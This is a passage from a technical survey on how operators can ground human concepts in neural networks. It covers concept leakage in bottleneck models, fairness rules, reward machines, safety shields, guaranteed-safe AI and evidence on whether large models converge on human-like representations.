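The rule's truth value rose from 0.09 to 0.94 over five iterations of further training. The network could have satisfied the rule in unwanted ways, for instance by no longer detecting stripes on the quagga, but it didn't. The truth value of "horse family with stripes" was still 0.97 for the quagga, while that of "zebra" had fallen to 0.08. But this is an illustration with one unusual animal, and everything in the loop depends on the probes. If the "stripes" probe detects something else, such as grassland, the operator is approving or rejecting a rule about grassland. Koh and colleagues raise a related objection to probes in general, that reading a concept accurately from a network doesn't show that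 the network uses it.

### The fairness experiment

An earlier, more substantial test of the loop used tables of personal data and no concept activation vectors. Wagner and d’Avila Garcez, in *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Fairness in AI*, simulated loan applicants whose true creditworthiness didn't depend on gender. They then distorted the recorded features to imitate reporting errors that differed between men and women. A network trained on these records treated the two groups differently. The researchers detected this with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the input features according to their contributions.

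They sorted the women into five groups by creditworthiness, $F_1$ to $F_5$, and the men into $M_1$ to $M_5$. They then added five rules of the form

$$\forall x \in F_i, \; y \in M_i: \; D(x) \leftrightarrow D(y),$$

where $D$ means "will default". After further training, the disparity fell from 0.64 to less than 0.001. (The paper calls this number "disparity impact". It has to be a difference between the groups, since the ratio that the paper defines under a similar name would be 1 for equal treatment.)

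An applicant's true creditworthiness is known only in a simulation, so for three real data sets, on income, credit risk and reoffending, the researchers ranked people by the network's own predictions and matched each fifth of one group with the same fifth of the other. Before the rules were added, the disadvantaged group received favourable predictions at no more than 0.4 times the rate of the other group. Afterwards, the networks met the fairness thresholds of a competing neural method and were on average 7.1% more accurate than that method.

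This is reasonable evidence that an operator can find an unwanted pattern, state the desired one in logic and train the network to follow it without ruining its accuracy. It is weaker evidence about which concepts the network learned, because the rules constrain the final answer $D$ and the network may satisfy them without any change in what its inner layers represent. Matching by rank also pushes the two groups towards equal outcomes whatever caused the difference between them. An operator with another definition of fairness would need other rules, and Wagner and d’Avila Garcez acknowledge that common definitions of fairness can be incompatible.

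### Concept leakage

The main objection to concept bottlenecks is that a labelled value can carry information that its label does not describe. For example, a driving network might have a single named concept, "red light", but also have to stop for pedestrians. It can output 0.1 for an empty road, 0.4 for a pedestrian with no red light, and 0.9 for a red light. Every value is correct when rounded to yes or no, but the inference layer receives the unrounded number and can learn that 0.4 means "stop". Researchers call this concept leakage. The operator sees a network that detects red lights perfectly and does not know that the same number also encodes whether a pedestrian is present.

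Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found strong evidence of this in the knee X-rays. They trained bottleneck models with one of the ten concepts each and compared each model with a predictor given that concept's true value. Since one sign of arthritis says little about overall severity, the predictors with true values had errors between 0.59 and 0.80. The jointly trained bottleneck models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 that joint training achieved with all ten concepts. Most of the information these models used therefore can't have been the concept they were named for.

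Joint training rewards the extractor for passing on extra information that improves the answer. Leakage can also occur without any such reward. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained an extractor for the two concepts "is a four" and "is a five" on handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. The right value was "no" for every image, so the true concepts carried no information about the digit. They then froze the extractor and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two probabilities. It was right 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The probabilities varied with the shape of the digit, and the second network learned to use that variation.

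Leakage explains why corrections can do harm. If the driver of the imaginary car sees no red light and corrects the 0.4 to 0, the value becomes more accurate, but the car drives at the pedestrian. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy and has a concept for tumour grade, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the model encodes evidence of spread in the "tumour grade" value, a doctor who corrects the grade unknowingly deletes that evidence.

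### Measuring leakage

Concept accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. Parisini and colleagues compared two joint models trained on computer-generated pictures of simple shapes, one with ten times the weight on concept labels. Both got essentially every concept and every answer right. When the researchers replaced all the predicted concept values with the true ones, the model with the higher weight still did as well as an inference layer trained on true concepts, while the other scored 67 percentage points below that layer.

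Their measure of leakage comes from information theory. For concept $i$ it is

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0, \; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where $\hat{c}_i$ is the value the network produces, $c_i$ is the true value, and $y$ is the answer. $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the answer. The score is therefore the extra information about the answer that the network's value carries, as a share of everything there is to know. A second score measures in a similar way how much concepts reveal about one another beyond what their true values do. Across eight data settings, the first score correlated with the damage done by corrections at between 0.49 and 0.84.

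Such scores are estimates. Using a different measure, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* that the choice of estimator affects how stable the result is. A low score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied the scores of Parisini and colleagues to four designs. The first of these scores was 0.052 for a standard bottleneck model, 0.098 for one that represents each concept by a vector, and 0.108 for one that represents concepts as probability distributions. An energy-based model scored only 0.002, because it predicted the answer from the image and not from its concepts. Each figure comes from a single training run.

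### What it costs to stop the leak

The most direct remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before it reaches the inference layer, and to train the two parts independently. A value such as 0.4 can then no longer carry information about the pedestrian in the example. Parisini and colleagues measured leakage in such "hard" models and found none distinguishable from zero.

Blocking the leak by training independently increases error more when the named concepts leave out something important to the task. In the X-ray experiments of Margeloiu and colleagues, independent training with all ten concepts had an error of 0.44, compared with 0.42 for joint training. With only the tenth concept, the error was 0.79 for independent training and 0.44 for joint training.

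Mahinpei and colleagues found that even when concepts are rounded to yes or no, a modest number of meaningless ones, drawn at random, can together capture a good deal about an image. This doesn't contradict the near-zero scores for hard models, because those scores subtract any information that the true values carry. But it does mean that a network can predict well from concepts that have nothing to do with the answer, so good predictions don't show that the concepts are relevant.

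A milder remedy is to keep joint training and increase $\lambda$. This reduces leakage, but Parisini and colleagues found that leakage levels off above zero, and that raising $\lambda$ beyond about 10 often makes the answers worse or increases leakage again.

Other researchers add unnamed dimensions next to the named concepts to hold the missing information. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this on artificial data with three unrelated concepts, where the answer was whether at least two were true. They labelled only two concepts and added a spare neuron for the third. The spare neuron didn't consistently learn the missing concept, and it sometimes picked up information about the labelled ones. A direct connection from the image to the answer restores accuracy, but *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) notes that it also makes the model harder to interpret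 and correct. If the radiologist deletes a bone spur from the concepts, the direct connection may still carry information about it.

Concept embedding models replace each concept's single number with a vector, and they often match the accuracy of ordinary networks. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that these models may be less interpretable than the original design, because a vector can hold more unintended information.

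Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, who led the work that introduced concept embeddings, thinks the critics have the wrong goal. He argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and that a model with an incomplete list will be too inaccurate to use if it has no leakage. He proposes training models so that their answers stay accurate when a person sets every concept to its true value. He calls leakage that survives this training "benign" because it improves the answers without interfering with corrections. He accepts that leakage could also encourage a model to rely on accidental patterns in its data, but regards that as a problem of neural networks in general.

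This could fix the problem with corrections, so the doctor who changes the tumour grade would get a sensible new recommendation. But she still couldn't tell from the named concepts that the model had also used evidence of spread. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete list can fully explain its predictions, whether it leaks or not. A critic might answer that a hard model's recommendation depends only on the values the doctor can see, so she can at least notice that nothing on the list concerns the spread of the cancer.

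## The view that rules belong outside the network, as goals and limits

Concept labels are expensive, and a concept learned from them can still carry information that its label doesn't describe. Some researchers therefore don't try to shape the network's inner concepts. In their approach, the operator writes goals and limits in a formal language, and separate software uses them to reward or block the system's actions.

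Most of this work is about reinforcement learning. An agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns a policy (a way of choosing actions) that collects as much reward as possible over time.

Many of an operator's requirements are about behaviour. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car. An engineer can write down in advance that the car must stay in the correct lane, stop at red lights and keep to the speed limit. The network has to learn how smoothly a particular passenger likes to be driven, because nobody can specify that beforehand. Rules about behaviour also don't depend on how the network works inside, so an engineer can apply them to a finished network from outside, or replace the network and keep the rules.

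### Reward machines

An agent in the real world can't perceive reward by itself, so someone has to program a reward function. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward Machines* that the agent usually sees only the numbers this function returns. They propose also showing the agent the function itself, written as a reward machine, a design they first published in 2018.

A reward machine has a finite set of states $U$, one of which is the starting state, and a set of terminal states $F$. It also has a list $P$ of named events. In its simplest form, two functions define what it does:

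$$\delta_u: U \times 2^P \to U \cup F, \qquad \delta_r: U \times 2^P \to \mathbb{R}.$$

Here $2^P$ is the set of all combinations of events that could occur at one moment. Given the current state and the events, $\delta_u$ returns the next state and $\delta_r$ returns the reward.

Toro Icarte and colleagues use an office laid out as a grid, where the agent has to fetch a coffee and deliver it without stepping on any decorations, which would break them. The machine needs two states besides the end:

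| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | Reaches the coffee machine | Carrying coffee | 0 |
| No coffee yet | Steps on a decoration | End | 0 |
| Carrying coffee | Reaches the office | End | 1 |
| Carrying coffee | Steps on a decoration | End | 0 |
| Either | Anything else | Unchanged | 0 |

If the agent walks to the office first, nothing happens. If it then gets coffee and returns, it earns 1. The agent's policy depends on both its position and the reward machine's state, because from the same corridor square it should move towards the coffee machine in one state and towards the office in the other. The agent loses its reward if it breaks a decoration, but the reward machine, like the penalties used in training, only discourages this and does not prevent it.

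Access to the reward machine speeds up learning. Suppose the agent reaches the office without coffee. An ordinary learner finds out only that this step earned nothing. With a reward machine, the software can also work out that the same step would have earned 1 if the agent had been carrying coffee, and add that imagined experience to the training data. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested this on a simulated running robot with six joints, which earned a reward for each lap between two points. It learned to complete an average of nine laps per episode. The same learning algorithm without the imagined experiences was no better than random after 30 million steps.

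They also tried adding intermediate rewards, since a single reward at the end gives the agent little to learn from. The bonus for moving from machine state $u$ to $u'$ is

$$\gamma\,\Phi(u') - \Phi(u),$$

where $\gamma = 0.9$ discounts later rewards and $\Phi$ is −0.9 before the coffee, −1 while carrying it and 0 at the end. Strangely, an agent that steps on a decoration before fetching the coffee gets a bonus of 0.9. But the discounted bonuses add up to 0.9 whatever the agent does from the start, even if it stands still forever, so they don't change which policy is best. They helped in the grid worlds, except with a method that learned each subgoal separately, and did not help in the tasks with continuous movement.

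These experiments show that agents learn faster when they can use the structure of the goal. They provide less evidence about whether agents pursue the intended goal, because the software always had correct information about which events had occurred. Toro Icarte and colleagues call the component that provides this information the labelling function, $L(s, a, s')$. It takes the situation before an action, the action and the situation after it, and returns the events. In the office, it only has to look up the agent's square on a map.

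### Shields

Shields are for limits that the agent must never break. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

The engineer first writes these requirements in temporal logic, which adds operators such as $G$ ("always") and $X$ ("at the next step") to ordinary logic. Part of the specification reads

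$$G(\text{level} > 0) \;\wedge\; G(\text{level} < 100).$$

The engineer also supplies a rough model of the environment. The model only needs to include the inflow when the valve is open, which is between 1 and 2 litres per second, and the outflow, which is between 0 and 1 litres per second. It can omit energy use, which the agent can learn.

Software then combines the specification and the model into a game with 602 states. In each round, the environment makes any move that the model allows, and the controller responds with an action. The software looks for the set $W$ of states from which the controller can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. The standard method starts with every state that isn't itself a violation and removes those from which the environment can force the game out of the set. It repeats this until nothing more drops out. In state $g$, after observing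 $l$, the shield allows the actions

$$\{a : \delta(g, l, a) \in W\},$$

where $\delta$ gives the next state of the game.

For the tank, this means the shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would bring the level to 100. The agent also can't close the valve when the level is below 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve may open again. Neither number appears in the specification. A check covering only the next second would allow either mistake, after which no safe action would remain.

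A shield can sit before the agent and give it a list of safe actions, or sit after it and replace unsafe choices. Both designs work during training, when an agent would otherwise learn which actions are dangerous by trying them. A shield placed after the agent also works with an already trained network, but it doesn't necessarily teach the agent to behave safely. If the agent receives the ordinary reward for whatever the shield did instead, that reward gives it no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. Even with a penalty for each unsafe proposal, Alshiekh and colleagues don't guarantee that the final policy is free of them, so the shield has to stay on.

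In the driving experiment, a simulated car learned to go around a block without hitting the walls. The software took two seconds to compute each shield. The car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. The shield only needed information about which side of the car had a wall less than 60 pixels away.

### Shields that work with probabilities

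The water-tank shield blocks any action that could lead to harm under its model. On a busy road, this might leave a car able only to stand still. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) limits the probability of harm instead. In its version of the arcade game PAC-MAN, this is the probability that a ghost catches the player within the next ten steps. Marra and colleagues point out that looking further ahead can take much more computation.

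*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) also allows for uncertain sensors. Its shield takes the agent's policy $\pi$ and reduces the probability of each action according to how likely that action is to be unsafe:

$$\pi^+(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s, a)\; \pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} P(\text{safe} \mid s, a')\; \pi(a' \mid s)}.$$

Take the driving image from earlier, where the probability that the car must stop is 0.92. Going is then safe with probability 0.08, and stopping is always safe. If the agent's policy is to go with probability 0.8, the shielded probability is

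$$\frac{0.08 \times 0.8}{0.08 \times 0.8 + 1 \times 0.2} \approx 0.24.$$

The shield reduces the risk considerably, but the car would still go about a quarter of the time when it almost certainly shouldn't. An operator who finds this unacceptable also needs a hard threshold. But the formula is differentiable, so the agent can learn from the shield's corrections through ordinary training.

### Stating intents to a mobile network

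Operators of mobile networks use reinforcement learning to divide up radio capacity, and they sometimes want to change what a trained agent does without retraining it. Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues (2025), in *SYMBXRL*, built a system that lets them do this in first-order logic. It translates the agent's numerical inputs and actions into terms such as "inc(users, Q4)", which means that the number of users has risen and is now in the top quarter of its range. The operator can then state an intent in similar terms:

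$$\forall u \in \text{Group}: \; \text{notSchedule}(a_t, u).$$

This rule forbids the agent's action at time $t$ from serving any user in the group. When the agent chooses an action that breaks the rule, the software searches its records for similar situations in which the agent followed the rule. It then substitutes the action that earned the most reward.

Duttagupta and colleagues tested this on an agent that decides which of seven users an antenna array should serve at the same time. They forbade it to serve user 6 for about 500 time steps. The agent complied, and its total reward rose above that of the unrestricted agent. Deleting user 6 from each of the agent's decisions also enforced the rule, but the agent's reward fell rapidly. In a separate test without a prohibition, the software replaced an action whenever its records contained a better one. This raised total reward by a median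 of 11.76% over ten episodes.

A second agent in the same work, which divided capacity among types of traffic, illustrates why operators might want to state intents directly. Duttagupta and colleagues compared two versions of it with different reward weights. One version was supposed to favour urgent traffic by keeping its queue short, but it did this only slightly better than the other. They conclude that adjusting the weights isn't enough to get the desired behaviour.

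Shielding inspired the system, but the system doesn't provide the proof that a shield does. It has no model to rule out future violations, and it relies on finding a suitable action in its records. The prohibition test covers only one user over one period. The concepts were also easy to ground, since user 6 is an entry in the network's own records and no sensor has to recognise it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

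*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes extending this kind of guarantee to much more capable systems. The approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The water-tank shield is a small example of the same idea, with the flow limits as its world model and the game-solving software as its verifier. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded research in this direction under the name Safeguarded AI.

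The programme appeals because an operator could rely on a system that nobody fully understands, since checking a proof can be much easier than finding one. Combining neural networks with formal proof checking already works in mathematics. Marra and colleagues cite AlphaProof and systems in which language models work with the proof checker Lean. But mathematical statements are exact, and checking their proofs requires no perception. A tank's behaviour fits into a small model, while it is much harder to model how a general-purpose assistant's advice will affect its readers, and Marra and colleagues point out that influencing people is also a way of affecting the world.

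As of 2026, the full programme remains a research goal. One open problem Marra and colleagues list is determining when guarantees about individual components extend to a complete system of neural networks, symbolic tools and ordinary software. Where a system cannot be fully certified, they suggest proving bounds on the probability of failure, certifying only some components, or limiting the guarantee to specified operating conditions.

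### What the guarantees assume

A shield's proof applies only as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. Alshiekh and colleagues build this condition into the game by counting any state in which the environment has departed from the model as a win for the controller. If a burst pipe poured 3 litres per second into the tank, the tank could overflow without contradicting the proof. They acknowledge that needing a model is the main downside of their method, but argue that this need is unavoidable when the safety of an action depends on the situation.

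The proof also assumes that the shield receives correct information. In another experiment, Alshiekh and colleagues shielded an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest. The agent's only input was the screen, but the shield received the depth, the oxygen level and the number of rescued divers directly from the game's simulator. A shield on a real submarine would need sensors for depth and oxygen, and some way of recognising divers.

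Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, studied what happens without such privileged information. In one simulation, an agent has to drive along a road, pick up a package and return home, with a penalty for running a red light. Its only camera faces forwards. An agent that treated its event detector's best guess as fact often drove through the intersection in reverse, where it couldn't see the light.

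Probabilities don't automatically solve this. Li and colleagues describe a mining robot that has to collect gold but can't reliably tell it from pyrite. Suppose it gives a certain square a 0.3 probability of containing gold. If it treats each dig there as a new, independent chance, then after $k$ digs its belief that it has found gold is

$$1 - 0.7^k,$$

which is 0.51 after two digs and about 0.97 after ten. But the square either contains gold or it doesn't, so the probability should stay at 0.3. In the experiments, the robot did dig repeatedly in the same place. A cleaning agent with the same flaw often stayed in the entrance hall, increasingly confident that the kitchen it had never entered was clean.

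Li and colleagues' best method was to train a network to estimate the reward machine's state from everything the agent had observed so far. Agents with this network did about as well as agents with perfect event detection. But in every environment except the mining task, training the network required 2,000 episodes labelled with the true machine states. These labels are a form of concept supervision, which leaving the network's concepts alone was supposed to avoid.

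These methods deal with uncertain detectors, but a detector that has learned the wrong concept can be wrong with high confidence. In the earlier example of an ambulance that may pass red lights, the extractor that confuses pedestrians with red lights might give a pedestrian 0.95 for "red light" and 0.02 for "pedestrian". The probabilistic shield then calculates that going is safe with probability 0.98. An agent that would otherwise go with probability 0.8 still goes with probability 0.797, even though the shield has followed its specification exactly.

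### The proponents' reply

Supporters of this approach can accept that grounding matters and still argue that the approach makes it a smaller problem, because a shield needs only the concepts named in its specification. The driving agent's network could represent the road in any way, since the shield needed only information about nearby walls. An operator can measure a few such quantities with dedicated sensors and test those sensors separately from the agent.

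Better detectors are also becoming easier to obtain. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024 that had not been trained for the task, to judge events in pictures of their traffic simulation. Using its answers to track the reward machine's state was nearly as accurate as using a detector trained on labelled examples.

Other researchers build detection errors into the method. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, have the agent learn the reward machine itself from unreliable event reports. Their method first uses Bayes' rule to convert each report into a probability that the event really happened. This can matter a great deal when events are rare. For example, suppose a coffee sensor is right 90% of the time on every square, only one of the office's 108 squares has coffee, and the agent is equally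 likely to be on any of them. A report of coffee is then correct only about 8% of the time:

$$\frac{0.9 \times 1}{0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 107} \approx 0.08.$$

The method then searches for a short reward machine that fits the recorded event histories, giving less weight to uncertain histories. If the agent later produces a history that probably doesn't fit, the search starts again. Parac and colleagues report that agents trained this way did about as well as agents with handwritten reward machines, and better than networks that had to remember past events without a reward machine.

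This works well for random sensor errors, but the calculation requires knowing how often the sensor is wrong. An operator who doesn't know that the extractor confuses pedestrians with red lights would enter the wrong error rate. The case for outside rules is therefore strongest where instruments can directly measure the relevant concepts, such as a water level or the distance to a wall. Detecting a concept like "pedestrian" usually requires another trained network, and someone then has to check what that network has learned.

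## The view that large models learn human concepts without imposed structure

Rules, concept labels and formal specifications all require people to put knowledge into a system by hand. Some researchers think most of this work is unnecessary. They expect a large enough network, trained on enough varied data, to learn concepts like "pedestrian" by itself, because such concepts help predict much of what happens in the world.

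### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues from the history of AI that general methods beat built-in human knowledge once computation becomes cheap enough. The program that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models that used more computation beat programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

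Sutton accepts that built-in knowledge helps in the short term, but claims that its benefits level off while computation keeps getting cheaper. Some of the results on rules fit this pattern. For example, DeepProbLog's lead over a plain network in digit addition shrank as the training data grew.

An operator who follows this advice would spend money on data and computation, and little on writing rules. But Sutton's argument is about performance. He wants agents that can make their own discoveries, and his examples don't show that they will discover the concepts people already use. A Go program, for instance, can win with ideas that no human player has. An operator who wants a system to learn what people mean by "pedestrian" needs a further argument for this approach.

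### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) summarises it as the claim that small summaries can capture what matters about complicated systems, and that many different learners come to use the same summaries. For example, a mouse fleeing from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but it doesn't need to track individual hairs, because their effects become negligible before they reach the mouse. Most other creatures or machines that have to predict the cat will need the same few facts.

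Under the hypothesis, these concepts also come in fairly distinct units. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a rotating gear. One system might track the gear's speed and temperature separately, while another tracks only a mixture of the two. The driving network's "red light or pedestrian" is also a mixture, and most learners should avoid such mixtures if the hypothesis is right.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when one learner's concepts are guaranteed to translate into another's. Two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each explains what the observations have in common with hidden variables of their own. Alice's hidden variable $\Lambda$ is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

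- Mediation: $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$. Once $\Lambda$ is known, neither observation gives any further information about the other.
- Redundancy: $H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \le \epsilon$ and $H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \le \epsilon$, where $H$ measures remaining uncertainty and $\epsilon$ is small. Either observation alone is nearly enough to work out $\Lambda$.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions for two separate regions. The regions have the same temperature, and once that temperature is known, the molecules in one region provide no information about those in the other.

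If Alice's variable $\Lambda$ is natural, Bob's variables must determine it, at least approximately, because both observations contain information about $\Lambda$ and Bob's variables account for everything the observations share. Conversely, Alice can be sure of a translation only if each observation alone reveals her concept, since Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his hidden variable.

This would help operators, who would only have to find each concept in the network (a problem called ontology identification) instead of teaching it. But natural latents don't always exist, and the theorem doesn't apply to the car that learned only "stop" and "go", because that network never has to predict what the camera will see. A network that had to predict the next frame of the video would benefit from representing pedestrians and red lights separately, since pedestrians walk and traffic lights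 don't. This is probably the natural abstraction view's best answer to the driving example. Even so, the theorem shows only that the information must be somewhere in Bob's variables. Bob could still store it mixed with other information or ignore it when making decisions.

Wentworth himself was cautious about relying on this. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), he gave about a 10% chance that deep learning would produce aligned AI if it continued on its current path.

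### Converging representations

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, claim that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their main measure compares which inputs two networks treat as similar. For an input $x$, let $N_f(x)$ be the $k$ other inputs that network $f$ represents most similarly to $x$. The agreement between networks $f$ and $g$ is the average over all inputs of

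$$\frac{|N_f(x) \cap N_g(x)|}{k}.$$

If $k$ is 10 and the networks share three of those neighbours, the score for that input is 0.3.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with different designs and training data, and found that those that did well on many tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. They also compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its similarities between captions matched a vision model's similarities between the pictures.

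Their main explanation is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. If the network in the car also had to drive the ambulance, confusing pedestrians with red lights would cause errors in training. They add that larger networks are better able to reach the best representation, and that networks tend towards simple solutions, which makes eccentric ones less likely.

For one family of learners they also give a derivation. These networks learn to tell whether two observations $a$ and $b$ occurred close together in time. With enough data, the similarity between their representations approaches

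$$\langle f(a), f(b) \rangle = \log \frac{P(a \mid b)}{P(a)} + c,$$

where the fraction measures how much more often $a$ occurs near $b$ than it does in general, and $c$ is a constant. If pictures and sentences both recorded every event without losing anything, these probabilities would be the same for both, so a vision network and a language network would learn the same similarities. Colours provide a real example. Networks that learn from text alone arrange colour words much as human vision arranges colours, and the colours that occur together in photographs give roughly the same layout.

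Real pictures and captions lose information. Huh and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that no image can easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Agreement between vision and language models reached only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest is noise or a real difference. They also limit the claim to systems that have to do well on many tasks, and suggest that a vehicle that only follows lanes might do better with shortcuts. The hypothesis therefore gives an operator a reason to start from a broadly trained model, but no reason to trust a narrow model's concepts.

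### How much networks really converge

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that models are converging "already overwhelming", but adds that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to. Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025) report in *High-level visual representations in the human brain* that large language models' representations also align with the brain's high-level visual representations.

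The main dispute is about how to measure convergence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) corrected similarity scores for the agreement expected by chance. After the correction, agreement about nearest neighbours still grew with model size, but most of the growth disappeared for centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure that takes all the similarities between inputs into account. The paper concluded that networks converge only locally. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) replies that the correction itself can remove the growth because of how it handles comparing many layers and keeping the highest score. Whether networks converge globally therefore remains an open question.

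The distinction matters to an operator because two networks could both treat pedestrians as similar to one another, while one groups pedestrians with cyclists and the other groups them with lampposts.

A high similarity score can also have causes other than shared concepts. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random weights were more similar to one another than trained ones were, with a CKA score of 0.864 compared with 0.612. The untrained models hadn't learned anything, so their similarity must have come from their shared architecture. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) tested four trained models. Words on related topics formed clear clusters in three of them, but synonyms did so in only one. This suggests that the models had learned more about which words tend to occur together than about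 what the words mean, though four models are a small sample.

Better measurements wouldn't fully settle whether models learn human concepts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects the debate to the disjunction problem in philosophy. An internal state that responds to both red lights and pedestrians might represent red lights and sometimes be mistaken, or it might correctly represent "red light or pedestrian". Two networks that both grouped red lights with pedestrians would agree perfectly, but neither would have the operator's concept. The paper suggests strengthening the hypothesis by examining what a representation does when the system carries out a task.

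### Whether the network uses the concept

Suppose an operator builds the car's controller on top of a large pretrained vision model. A probe, a simple classifier used to find concepts in a trained network's internal activity, detects pedestrians with 99% accuracy. The operator then trains a small decision layer on images labelled "stop" or "go". If almost every pedestrian in those images is on a marked crossing, the decision layer may learn to respond to the white stripes. If it does, the probe will still detect someone who steps out between parked cars, but the car won't stop. To find this fault, an engineer would have to change the "pedestrian" pattern inside the network, keep everything else the same and see whether the decision changes.

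*Convergence Without Understanding* provides some evidence that models can share representations without sharing reasoning. In language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, the similarity between their representations was concentrated in the layers that process the input and didn't extend to the computation that leads to a decision. It was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. Larger models may behave differently, but the result is a good reason not to treat agreement in the early layers as evidence about what drives an answer.

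### Reshaping networks with human judgements

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) compared vision models with people on a task of picking the odd one out of three pictures. A network's choice is the picture left over after pairing the two whose representations are most similar.

The models handled close comparisons, such as those between dog breeds, much better than broad ones. People group dogs with fish because both are animals, even though they look different. One standard image classifier placed lizards near some plants and fruits because the pictures had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

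To correct this, the researchers used human judgements in three steps:

1. They started with 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that 12,340 people had made about pictures of 1,854 objects. They fitted a simple transformation of a large vision model's representations so that its choices, and its uncertainty, matched people's. This model became the "teacher".
2. The teacher labelled ten million new sets of three pictures. To include broad distinctions, the researchers sorted the pictures into groups and often drew two from one group and one from another.
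3. They trained other vision models to reproduce the teacher's answers.

The teacher's answers are probabilities. If $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between pictures $i$ and $j$, the probability that they form the closest pair is

$$\frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}.$$

For example, if a dog and a fish have a similarity of 2, the dog and a fern 1, and the fish and the fern 0, the fern is the odd one out with probability 0.67. A student model therefore also learns how uncertain each choice is.

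The researchers also collected new human judgements for three types of comparison. Random guessing would match people's majority choice a third of the time.

| Type of comparison | Models before | Models after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Across a category boundary | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

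The largest gains came in the broad comparisons, as Muttenthaler and colleagues had predicted. Models can score above the human figure because they had to match the majority answer, and individual people often disagree with it. The models' uncertainty also became more like people's. In the broad comparisons, its correlation with people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

The new representations also helped with other tasks. When the models classified images after seeing one labelled example of each class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 tests. It also improved on images from subpopulations missing from the training data, and by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them.

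These results count against the claim that ordinary training at scale is enough. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, large models trained on both text and images, did about as well as the better vision models or slightly better, but clearly worse than the retrained ones. Newer models may have narrowed the gap. The study doesn't support explicit symbols either, because a hierarchy emerged from similarity judgements without anyone giving the networks a taxonomy.

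An operator who wants one particular concept would still need more than this, because similarity depends on the purpose of the comparison. For example, a pedestrian and a red light are alike to a driver deciding whether to stop. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models ignore context, that people from different cultures may judge similarity differently, and that copying human judgement can copy its flaws.

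### Whether solvers and proof checkers vindicate symbolic methods

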